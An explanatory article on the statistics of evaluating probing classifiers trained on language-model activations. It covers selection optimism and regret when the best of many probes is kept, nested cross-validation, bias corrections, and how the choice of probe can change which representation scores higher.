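# Model selection and statistical validity in the evaluation of probing classifiers

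## What is a probe, and what is chosen before it gets a score?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations to test whether some property of the input can be predicted from them. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains.

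Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use probes to test whether a language model represents something such as the truth of a statement. Developers use probes as detectors that need little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use the activations of Google's model Gemini to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed detectors that Google has since deployed. In both settings, people tend to train many probes for one question and keep the best. This is called model selection, and it makes the resulting scores harder to interpret.

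Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* traces the idea of probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent words). Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear classifier probes under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked with image classifiers, fitting a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer and preventing the probes' training from altering the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model to take measurements.

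### One task from start to finish

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes/no tasks for probes. In one, each prompt is just an athlete's name, and the property to predict is whether that athlete plays basketball. "Jimmy Butler" is labelled 1 and "Steve Balboni", a baseball player, is labelled 0. From here on, a task means one labelled dataset like this, with one property to predict.

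The researcher feeds each name to Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google with 42 layers. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token at every layer. For each prompt, Kantamneni and colleagues keep only the last token's vector at layer 20. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can include information from the whole prompt.

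The probe in this example is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the vector x by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for basketball players and low for the others. It also penalises large weights, which matters because the vectors have many entries. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter model for which a probe of this kind has 3,584 weights. Kantamneni and colleagues train on at most 1,024 examples. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly, whatever they are, so we learn very little from its success on the training examples.

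The researcher therefore scores the probe on names that were not in its training data. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which many papers call AUROC. It is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The curve plots true positives against false positives as the decision threshold moves. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

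Suppose the test set holds only six names. The three basketball players score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three other athletes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one positive and one negative:

| Positive's score | Against 0.6 | Against 0.3 | Against 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | higher | higher | higher |
| 0.7 | higher | higher | higher |
| 0.4 | lower | higher | higher |

The positive example has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half a pair.) The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would not change it. But if the negative example that scored 0.6 had scored 0.35, the AUC would have been 1. In a test set this small, each pair counts for a ninth of the AUC, which is one reason real test sets are larger. Those used by Kantamneni and colleagues have at least 100 examples, and 1,945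 on average.

A working detector needs a threshold above which it raises the alarm, and AUC leaves this out. On the same scores, the probe above gets four of the six names right with a threshold of 0.5 and five with a threshold of 0.65. Kramár and colleagues have to fix a threshold, so they report a weighted error rate instead of AUC. They count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

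### The choices behind the score

Before the 0.89 could appear, somebody had to settle at least five things.

Kantamneni and colleagues use layer 20 because probes trained directly on the activations did best there. Wu and Wei compared layers on a true/false task built from pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps". In all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the best layer was 64 to 80 per cent of the way through the network. Probing that layer instead of the last one lowered the probe's error (1 minus the AUC) by 0.018 to 0.085.

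**Token position or pooling.** A probe can read one token, or it can combine many by taking the mean, the maximum or a learned weighting (attention). In a chat model, even "the last token" is ambiguous. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares three special tokens around the end of the user's turn with a mean over the words of the task, and keeps the combination of position and layer that does best on held-out data. The best choice can also depend on the number of labels. Wu and Wei found that the last token did best with 100 labels, but with 10,000, a learned weighting of the last 64 positions was ahead by 0.025 to 0.046.

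*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took its direction from last tokens only, then compared applying it to the last token with applying it to every token and taking the maximum. The maximum was worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUC. This loss shows that the direction does not carry over to other positions, but a probe fitted to all the tokens might have done better.

**Probing method.** This is the recipe for making the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues use five:

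- logistic regression;
- logistic regression after principal component analysis, which first compresses the vector to its main directions of variation;
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a new example by the labels of the training examples most like it;
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron, i.e. a small neural network.

A more elaborate probe does not always perform better. When Wu and Wei replaced their linear probe with a small neural network on the true/false task with a million labels, AUC fell by 0.001 on average across 13 models. Kramár and colleagues, whose prompts can run to a million tokens, put much of their design work into pooling, because averaging over a very long text can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage.

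**Hyperparameters** are settings that training does not adjust, such as the strength of the penalty on large weights or the number of neighbours. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten settings for each of five methods, which makes 50 candidates for every task, even with the layer and position already fixed. Wu and Wei choose among five depths and eight penalties for most of their models, which makes 40 candidates.

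A **seed** is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and what it controls differs from paper to paper. In Wu and Wei's paper, it determines which training examples the probe gets and, for one of their two designs, the order of those examples. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), it determines how the data is split into training and test sets. Kramár and colleagues use it to vary the probe's random starting weights. They train every design from 100 seeds and keep the one that does best on validation data. The starting weights should hardly matter for a linear probe because, as Alain and Bengio note, its training problem is convex, which means it has no local minimum worse than the global one. A small neural network has no such guarantee. "Averaged over three seeds" can therefore refer to quite different sources of variation, so it helps to check what the seed controls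 in each paper.

All the probes that compete for one task, across whichever of these choices the researcher leaves open, form its candidate set.

### Training, validation and test data

Researchers split the labelled examples into training, validation and test data. They use the training data to fit each candidate probe's weights, and the validation data to choose which candidate to keep and, for a detector, usually to set the threshold as well. The choice needs separate data because a flexible probe can do well on its training data by memorising them. Researchers use the test data only to report a score, once every choice has been made. The chosen probe's validation score is not a sound substitute, because the probe may have won partly by luck on those examples. That score tends to be higher than the probe's true performance, a bias called selection optimism.

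The split protects against this only if the parts are separate, which takes some care to ensure with text. Wu and Wei dropped one public dataset in which more than half of the test examples overlapped with the training data. In their own true/false task, they split the data by relation, so that no kind of fact, such as birthplace or military branch, appears in both the training and test data.

When labels are few, a researcher may not be able to spare any for a separate validation set, and can instead use cross-validation on the training set, keeping the test set aside. With 60 labelled names, for example, the researcher splits them into six groups of ten, fits the probe on five groups, computes its AUC on the sixth, and repeats this until every group has been left out once. The average of the six AUCs is the score for one setting of the hyperparameters. The researcher scores the other nine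 settings the same way, keeps the best, and normally refits the probe with that setting on all 60 names.

Here too, related examples have to stay in the same group. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses five groups and keeps each passage within one of them.

Kantamneni and colleagues vary the procedure with the number of training examples, n:

| Training examples | How they choose the setting |
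|---|---|
| n ≤ 3 | highest AUC on the training examples themselves |
| 3 < n ≤ 12 | leave out two examples at a time |
| 12 < n ≤ 128 | six-fold cross-validation, as above |
| n > 128 | one split, 80% training and 20% validation |

An AUC needs at least two examples, one positive and one negative. At the top of the table, with three examples, there is little basis for choosing between settings because many will fit the training data equally well. The six-fold rule starts at 13 examples, where each group has only two or three examples and its AUC is therefore crude.

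### Sparse autoencoders and SAE probes

A probe can read the activations directly or read a transformed version of them, and the word *representation* covers both. The transformation that matters most below is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*.

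An SAE's encoder computes the latents from the activations and sets those below a threshold to zero. Its decoder approximates the original vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each latent. Training uses no labels. It penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and, separately, the number of nonzero latents. Researchers hope that each latent will represent one recognisable concept, unlike most individual numbers in the original activations.

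SAEs vary in width (the total number of latents) and L0 (the average number that are non-zero at once). The widths released for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B range from about 16,000 to a million. One SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues use has 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114, so on average about one latent in 1,150 is non-zero.

An SAE probe is a probe trained on a few of these latents. To pick them, Kantamneni and colleagues compute each latent's mean over the positive training examples and its mean over the negative ones, then keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference. A latent that averages 3.0 on basketball players and 0.2 on other athletes ranks above one that averages 5.0 and 4.5. They use the absolute difference because a latent that is active only on negatives is just as informative. For example, when the task is to classify whether a historical figure is male, the best single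 latent is active on references to women. The probe is a logistic regression trained on the k chosen latents, usually with k = 16 or k = 128.

If a latent matches the property, a probe with 16 inputs should be able to learn it from fewer examples than one with thousands, which is why SAE probes were expected to help. They also add width, L0 and k to the choices. The baseline probe, which they have to beat, is trained directly on the activations.

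### Three claims that rest on probe scores

People use probe scores to support at least three different claims, and each of them needs its own comparison.

**The property is readable from the representation.** Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. That depends on what a probe could score without anything the network had learned. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Sometimes the words of the prompt are enough for a high score. Wu and Wei found that a classifier that only registers which words and word pairs occur in a text reached AUCs between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 public safety datasets.

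**One representation makes the property easier to read than another.** Testing this claim requires the same task and labels on two representations, such as two layers, or activations and SAE latents. The representation that is easier to read need not contain more information. A later layer computes its activations from those of an earlier one, so it cannot contain more information about the label. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 0.94 near the input to 0.31 near the output. The deeper layers had put information that was already present into a form that a linear probe could use.

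**A new method is useful if it improves on the detector someone would otherwise have built.** That person already has other methods and will choose among them on validation data. The new method should therefore be tested by adding it to the candidates and comparing the resulting detector with the one they would have built without it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes this way on their 113 tasks. Cost can matter as much as accuracy. The alternative for Kramár and colleagues was to have a second language model judge every request, which could double the cost of serving each request if that model is as capable as the one answering it.

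## How much does picking the highest-scoring probe distort its score?

The highest validation AUC in a candidate set is partly due to luck, so it tends to overstate how well the winning probe works. The winning probe may also not be the best one in the set. The size of both effects depends on how noisy each score is, how many candidates there are, and how similar the candidates are.

### Optimism and regret

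Suppose m trained probes compete for one task. Probe i has a true AUC θ_i, the value it would reach on an unlimited supply of new examples from the same source. Its validation AUC is

V_i = θ_i + ε_i

where the noise ε_i averages zero over repeated draws of the validation set. Any one probe, taken alone, therefore has an unbiased score. The researcher keeps the probe with the highest V, which we can call w. Writing E for the average over validation sets, we get

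E[V_w] ≥ max θ_i ≥ E[θ_w]

The first inequality holds because the winning score is the highest on every validation set, so it is never lower than the score of the probe with the highest true AUC. Averaged over validation sets, that probe's score equals its true AUC, so the winning score must average at least that much. The second inequality holds because no winner can have a higher true AUC than that probe.

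Selection optimism is E[V_w] − E[θ_w], and selection regret is max θ_i − E[θ_w]. Because max θ_i is at most E[V_w], regret can't be larger than optimism on average.

For example, suppose two probes have true AUCs of 0.87 and 0.85, and each validation score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.0275. The worse probe scores higher on about 30% of validation sets. The highest score averages 0.878, but the selected probe's true AUC averages 0.864, so the optimism is 0.014. Always selecting the better probe would give a true AUC of 0.870, so the regret is 0.006.

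If the better probe had been ahead by 0.2 instead of 0.02, it would nearly always have scored higher, and both regret and optimism would be close to zero. If the two probes had been equally good, regret would be exactly zero because neither choice would be wrong, but optimism would be at its largest, so this case gives a useful upper limit on optimism. Optimism equals the average noise in the winner's score, which can't exceed the average of the largest noise among the candidates. It reaches that limit when the candidates are equally good, because the one with the largest noise then always scores highest.

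### How large is it for an AUC?

If m probes are equally good and their scores have independent normal noise with standard deviation s, the optimism is c_m × s, where c_m is the expected value of the largest of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This factor is 1.16 for 5 probes and 2.25 for 50, so this tenfold increase in probes slightly less than doubles the optimism.

Independent noise is unrealistic for probes. The candidates are all scored on the same validation examples, and most of them read the same activations, so a handful of mislabelled names will hurt all of them. Suppose that the noise of any two candidates has correlation r. We can then split each candidate's noise into a shared part and a private part:

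ε_i = s × (√r × Z + √(1−r) × U_i)

Z is the same for every candidate, and each U_i is a separate standard normal draw. Z shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which probe scores highest, and its average is zero. The optimism therefore comes only from the U_i terms and equals c_m × s × √(1−r).

That leaves s. A widely used formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error of an AUC of A, measured on n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples:

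s² = [A(1−A) + (n₁−1)(Q₁−A²) + (n₀−1)(Q₂−A²)] / (n₁n₀)

with Q₁ = A/(2−A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1+A). Q₁ approximates the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. The formula needs them because pairs that share an example are not independent. (The nine pairs in the basketball table came from only six names.)

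For an AUC of 0.85 on 100 positives and 100 negatives, Q₁ is 0.7391 and Q₂ is 0.7811. The three terms in the numerator are 0.13, 1.65 and 5.80. Dividing their sum, about 7.57, by the 10,000 positive-negative pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0275. If the pairs had been independent, it would have been 0.0036, so the number of pairs greatly overstates how much data there is.

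| Equally good candidates | c | Optimism, independent noise | Optimism, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.062 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.069 | 0.031 |

These sizes are realistic. At 1,024 training examples, Kantamneni and colleagues hold out about 205 for validation and choose among 50 candidates. If r were 0.8, which is only an assumption here, a winning validation AUC of 0.878 could easily belong to a probe whose true AUC is 0.85. Logistic regressions with neighbouring penalties are nearly the same probe, so their r will be close to 1. A nearest-neighbour probe and a set of decision trees have less in common, so their r should be lower. A researcher can estimate r by resampling the validation examples many times and measuring how strongly the candidates' AUCs correlate.

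The distortion is much larger with small validation sets. With 129 training examples, the same 80/20 split leaves 26 for validation. If 13 are in each class, the standard error of an AUC of 0.85 is 0.078, and the optimism from picking the best of 50 candidates at r = 0.8 is about 0.08. The normal approximation starts to become inaccurate at this size because an AUC can't go above 1.

### What a fresh test set repairs

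On fresh test data, the noise in the selected probe's score is unrelated to why it was selected. Its test score therefore averages θ_w, whichever probe w is, without the optimism in its validation score. With 50 equally good probes and r = 0.8, the selected probe scores 0.878 on the validation data and 0.85 on the test data, on average.

The regret remains. In the example with two probes, the test score averages 0.864, which is the average true AUC of the selected probes, but the better probe has an AUC of 0.87. The test score is also still noisy. Its standard error is again 0.0275 on 100 positives and 100 negatives. On 1,945 examples, the average size of the test sets that Kantamneni and colleagues use, it would be about 0.009 if the classes were balanced.

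This holds only if the researcher uses the test set for nothing else. If they compute the test AUC of all 50 probes and report the highest, the test set has become another validation set and the average goes back up to 0.878. The same thing happens more gradually when someone looks at the test results for three layers and writes up the best one, or changes the pooling after a disappointing test score.

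Choosing on the test set can also bias a comparison between methods. Suppose two methods are equally good, but one has 50 candidates and the other has 5. If we report each method's best score on the data used for choosing, the first method's expected score is more than 0.01 higher at r = 0.8. This could matter especially for SAE probes, which have extra settings.

### Measurements with real classifiers

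The calculation above assumes normal noise and the same correlation between every pair of candidates. Two older studies instead measured the distortion with real training procedures. Neither is about probes, but the first uses data that, like probing data, has far more features than labelled examples.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 examples, 20 in each class. Each example had 6,000 features of pure noise, imitating measurements of gene activity, so the true error rate of any classifier was 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the cross-validation error of the best setting. This error was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets for a nearest-centroid classifier with one setting to tune, and on 38% for a support vector machine with two. On independent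 test data, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance.

If 40 predictions were made by independent coin flips, fewer than 12 would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. Cross-validated predictions are not independent, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

The support vector machine used just three features, which Varma and Simon chose afresh in each round of cross-validation, without looking at the left-out example. Only the tuning happened outside this loop. Choosing the features on all the data first would have been a worse mistake. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which this gave error estimates close to zero on data with no difference between the classes. Anyone training an SAE probe therefore has to rank the latents within each round, using only that round's training examples.

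Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied how selection affects which model is chosen as well as its score. They began with artificial data, for which they could compute the true error. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and tuned a flexible classifier (kernel ridge regression) on each, step by step, to lower its cross-validation error. The cross-validation error kept falling for as long as they continued, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the tuning had begun to fit quirks of the 64 examples.

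They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, using 100 random splits into training and test data for most of them. The simpler version uses one scale setting for all the features, while the more flexible version uses a separate scale for each. The flexible version can match the simpler one by setting all its scales to the same value, so with ideal settings it could never do worse. In practice, the simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the flexible version was significantly better on only one.

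The largest gap was on a heart disease dataset with 13 features and 170 training examples. The simpler version made 16.7% errors on the test data, and the version with separate scales made 22.8%. Yet the version with separate scales did better on the tuning criterion, a leave-one-out squared error, with 37.0 against 42.6. This is regret, and testing on fresh data can detect it but can't fix it. Adding candidates can improve the performance of the best one in the set and still lower the performance of the one that gets selected.

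Cawley and Talbot argue that people pay too much attention to whether a selection criterion is unbiased. An error that is the same for every candidate doesn't change which one is picked, but a criterion that is right on average often picks the wrong candidate if its scores vary widely from sample to sample. When they increased the validation set from 64 to 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best ones, and fewer of the chosen classifiers performed badly.

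Researchers sometimes tune the settings once on all the data, perhaps in a preliminary study, and then run cross-validation with those settings fixed. Every test fold has then already influenced the settings. Cawley and Talbot compared this with tuning afresh inside each fold. Tuning once gave a lower reported error on all 13 benchmarks, and the difference was significant on 11, even though there were only two settings to tune.

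| Benchmark | Error, tuned once on all data | Error, tuned inside each fold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 26.28% | 27.47% | 1.19 |
| thyroid | 3.74% | 4.28% | 0.54 |
| heart | 16.34% | 16.57% | 0.24 |
| twonorm (artificial) | 2.48% | 2.50% | 0.02 |

A bias of one point can decide a comparison. When Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers on the breast cancer data, tuning each one properly, the best and worst differed by only 0.2 points.

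Cawley and Talbot also showed that this bias can decide a comparison between classifiers. Many papers that used these benchmarks had tuned on only the first five splits, then used the median of the five chosen settings on all 100 splits. With proper tuning, the three classifiers were indistinguishable across the 13 benchmarks, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. Cawley and Talbot then switched one classifier to the median procedure and changed nothing else. Its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, and the difference was significant on a standard test.

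Only part of that advantage comes from test examples that had been used in tuning. Cawley and Talbot still found the bias when they repeated the experiment on artificial data with no overlap between training and test examples. The test error was correct for the particular settings they tested, but a median of five noisy choices is better than a typical single choice, so the error was too low for someone who has to tune on a single dataset. A score on fresh data is unbiased for what was tested, which may not be the procedure a reader intends to follow.

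### Nested cross-validation

When labels are too scarce for a separate test set, a researcher can use cross-validation twice, once to choose the settings and once to assess the choice. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first clearly separating these two uses. Varma and Simon recommend running the selection inside the assessment.

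Take the 60 labelled names from before, with ten hyperparameter settings to choose from:

1. Split the 60 names into six outer groups of ten, and put the first group aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other 50, in five inner groups of ten, to get an average AUC for each of the ten settings.
3. Take the setting with the highest average and train a probe with it on all 50 names.
4. Compute this probe's AUC on the outer group that was put aside in step 1.
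5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other five outer groups, and average the six outer AUCs. This average is the score to report.
6. To get a probe to use, run ordinary cross-validation on all 60 names, pick a setting, and train on all 60.

The inner averages are optimistic because of selection, but they are used only to choose a probe and are never reported. Each outer group is a small test set for a probe chosen without it. Related examples have to stay in the same group in both loops.

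The winning setting may differ from one outer group to the next. Nested cross-validation estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, performs on average with 50 training examples, rather than how well any one probe performs. The final probe is trained on 60, so the estimate is usually slightly pessimistic.

In Varma and Simon's simulations, the error estimated by nested cross-validation was very close to the error on independent test data. This held both for pure noise and for data in which ten of the 6,000 features really differed between the classes. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which tested the method on models that predict the properties of chemicals, also found the outer loop's estimates free of selection bias and calls the inner loop's estimates untrustworthy. It warns that holding out too many examples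 in the inner loop leaves too few for training, which can lead to selecting a model that is too simple.

### Correcting the winning score

Another approach is to keep the ordinary cross-validation score and subtract an estimate of its optimism. Tibshirani and Tibshirani, in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-validation*, propose a version that needs no further training. They work with error rates, so the winner is the setting with the lowest average error over K folds. For each fold k, they compare the error e_k of the overall winner θ̂ with the error of whichever setting θ̂_k did best on that fold alone:

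estimated bias = (1/K) × Σ [e_k(θ̂) − e_k(θ̂_k)]

They add this to the winner's cross-validation error. The overall winner was not picked specifically for fold k, so its error there is roughly unbiased, whereas θ̂_k was picked because it had the lowest error on that fold. The difference between their errors on fold k stands in for the difference between the winner's error on a new dataset and its error on the dataset used to choose it.

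On a cancer dataset with 4,718 genes, the lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%, while the error on held-out data was 8%. Correcting for selection added 2.7 points to the cross-validation error, bringing it to 7.4%. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the held-out error averaged 7.8%.

The method is less reliable when folds are small. In a simulation on pure noise, with 40 examples and 1,000 features, the true error was 50%. A nearest-neighbour classifier's lowest cross-validation error was 43%, and the correction raised it to 58%. Each fold held only four examples, so some setting would nearly always do very well on it by chance. An AUC computed on ten names would probably have the same problem, because it compares at most 25 pairs and a perfect score is easy to get. The estimated bias is also never negative, so the correction makes the estimate worse when the lowest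 error wasn't too optimistic. With 400 examples, 100 features and a real signal, the same classifier's lowest cross-validation error was 29.1%, its test error was 28.4%, and the corrected estimate was 30.5%.

A bootstrap estimate of the bias takes more computation. The researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the original examples, with replacement, and runs the whole cross-validation on it for every setting. The original winner will usually score lower there than the new winner, and the average difference over many such datasets estimates the bias. Copies of an example have to stay in the same fold, or the probe will be tested on examples it was trained on.

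The costs differ a great deal, even in the small example with 60 names and ten settings, where ordinary cross-validation and the final refit take 61 training runs:

| Method | What it estimates | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction from the existing folds | optimism in the winning score | 0 |
| Nested cross-validation | average performance of the whole recipe with 50 examples | 306 |
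| Bootstrap with 100 resamples | optimism in the winning score | 6,000 |
| Separate test set | true performance of the chosen probe | 0, but it uses up labels |

A logistic regression on 60 stored activation vectors trains in a fraction of a second, so the 306 extra runs for nested cross-validation are practical for most probes. With so few labels, it is also the safer choice. Tibshirani and Tibshirani object to the amount of computation it requires, which is a reasonable objection for large models. None of these methods reduces regret, because they change the reported score but not which probe is chosen. Reducing regret requires making the choice less noisy, by using more validation data or comparing fewer candidates.

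### Deciding whether to switch

A new candidate is often compared with the model already in use, and this comparison is optimistic too. The new candidate was usually chosen because it scored highest among several, while the old model was not, so the measured gain is too large on average.

In *BRIDGE*, an October preprint, Sunaryono (2026) counted how often this leads to a bad decision. The data are ordinary tables, many of them medical, and the existing model is a set of boosted decision trees with a threshold of 0.5. Sunaryono used validation data to pick the best of 173 alternatives, which use other thresholds or mix in other classifiers. The naive rule is to switch to that alternative whenever its validation score is higher than the existing model's. Sunaryono counted a switch as a false improvement if the alternative scored no higher than the existing model on data reserved for this check.

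Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the switches under the naive rule were false improvements. The rate was 38% to 64% when the validation gain was at most half a percentage point, and 0% to 4% when it was more than two points.

BRIDGE is a stricter rule for accepting a switch. It splits the validation data into three parts, chooses a candidate on two of them and scores it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. It then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and accepts the switch only if the gain exceeds 0.005 in at least about 95% of the resamples. On 11 datasets not used to develop the rule, false improvements made up 1.1% of the switches BRIDGE accepted, compared with 19.1% for the naive rule. However, BRIDGE also missed many real improvements. Per 100 decisions, it made 24.9 switches that really gained more than 0.005, compared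 with 59.5 for the naive rule.

A plain holdout, which reserves part of the validation data to test the winner, was about as safe, with a false improvement rate of 1.3% or 3.2% depending on the split. It accepted fewer switches, 14 to 17 per 100 decisions compared with 26, because each label could be used to pick the winner or to test it, but not both.

Selection optimism was a modest part of the problem on these 11 datasets. The validation gain in F1 was too high by 0.0034 on average. This is far below the figures in the AUC table above, but there were 1,800 validation examples and the candidates were closely related. Sunaryono also tested each part of the rule on its own. Choosing and scoring on separate data reduced false improvements from 19.1% to 10.8%, while requiring a positive gain in nearly all the resamples reduced them to 7.0%. With the resampling and the 0.005 margin both in place,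 separate data made no significant further difference. Most of the false improvements seem to have been small gains that noise could have produced even without selection among candidates.

The study's single author recorded the plans in advance, but not with an outside registry. The rule also works only with scores computed from yes/no predictions, so it would need changes to work with AUC. The result most relevant to a large candidate set comes from another group of 11 datasets, on which Sunaryono increased the number of candidates from 173 to 11,249. False improvements rose from 3.4% to 9.2% of accepted switches when the same data both chose and judged the winner, with the resampling and the margin still in place. They rose from 1.2% to 3.4% when the two steps used separate data.

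## Can the choice of probe change the verdict on a representation?

With enough validation data, the noise in probe scores becomes too small to affect which probe wins. Two researchers can still disagree about which of two representations is better, because a score belongs to a representation and a probe together. Take two invented representations, A and B, and their AUCs on one task:

| Representation | Linear probe | Neural probe |
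|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A researcher who always uses a linear probe finds that representation A is better by 0.04. A researcher who uses the best probe for each representation finds that B is better by 0.02. If the test set is large enough to make noise negligible, both results are correct, and repeating either comparison would give the same answer.

The choice of probe can change which of two representations scores higher if one holds more of its information in combinations of numbers. For example, two numbers in a vector might each be 0 or 1, with the label positive when they are equal. A linear probe has an AUC of 0.5 on this task whatever weights it gives them, while a small neural network can reach 1.

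The choice of probe does not always change the verdict. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but left the ranking of the representations unchanged.

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers testing language models for knowledge of grammar proposed several rules for choosing a probe. They worked mostly with ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, and with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. These models are small and old by current standards, so the figures below are mainly of historical interest, but the arguments apply to any network.

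### Use the best-performing probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a researcher should always use the probe that performs best, however complex it is. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information a representation R contains about a property T. This is the mutual information:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing R, in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but a probe q gives an upper limit on it. The probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T|R), is the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the correct label. This can't be lower than H(T|R), so

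I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

One of Pimentel and colleagues' tasks is to label each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on). In English, the entropy of the labels, H(T), is 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT has a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits would have shown only that the vectors contain at least 3.11 bits. This lower bound is also correct but less informative, so there is no reason to prefer the weaker probe. For each estimate, the team trained 50 neural networks, kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy and reported its cross-entropy on test data, which avoids selection optimism.

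However, we can't tell which of two quantities is larger from their lower limits alone. If A contains at least 3.38 bits and B at least 3.22, B may still contain more. In the study itself, the estimate for BERT was lower than the estimate for fastText in six of the eleven languages. But BERT can't contain less information than fastText, because a fastText vector depends only on the word, and BERT's vector for a word in a sentence is enough, in principle, to identify that word.

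Pimentel and colleagues also prove a result that limits their own proposal. If BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context, someone could in principle recover the whole sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would give the same score to any representation from which the sentence can be recovered, and that score would tell us about the language rather than the network. Real probes give different scores because the information is easier to extract from some representations than others with a given probe and amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues leave a proper definition of ease of extraction to future work.

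### Subtract what the probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were worried about the opposite problem, that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. To measure this, they built control tasks. For part-of-speech labelling, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn according to how common each of the 45 tags is, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then define

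selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe and a neural probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units were almost equally accurate, but the neural probe was much better at memorising random tags:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
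| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with high accuracy and high selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

They also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that had random weights:

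| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Neural: accuracy | Neural: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

With either probe, layer 1 has higher accuracy and layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1's accuracy may be higher because word identity is easier to read from it. The table also contains a small reversal like the one between A and B. Layer 2 scores higher than the untrained network with the linear probe (96.6% to 96.3%) but lower with the neural probe (97.0% to 97.1%). The second gap could easily be noise, since an accuracy of 97% on about 40,000 words has a standard error of nearly 0.1 points.

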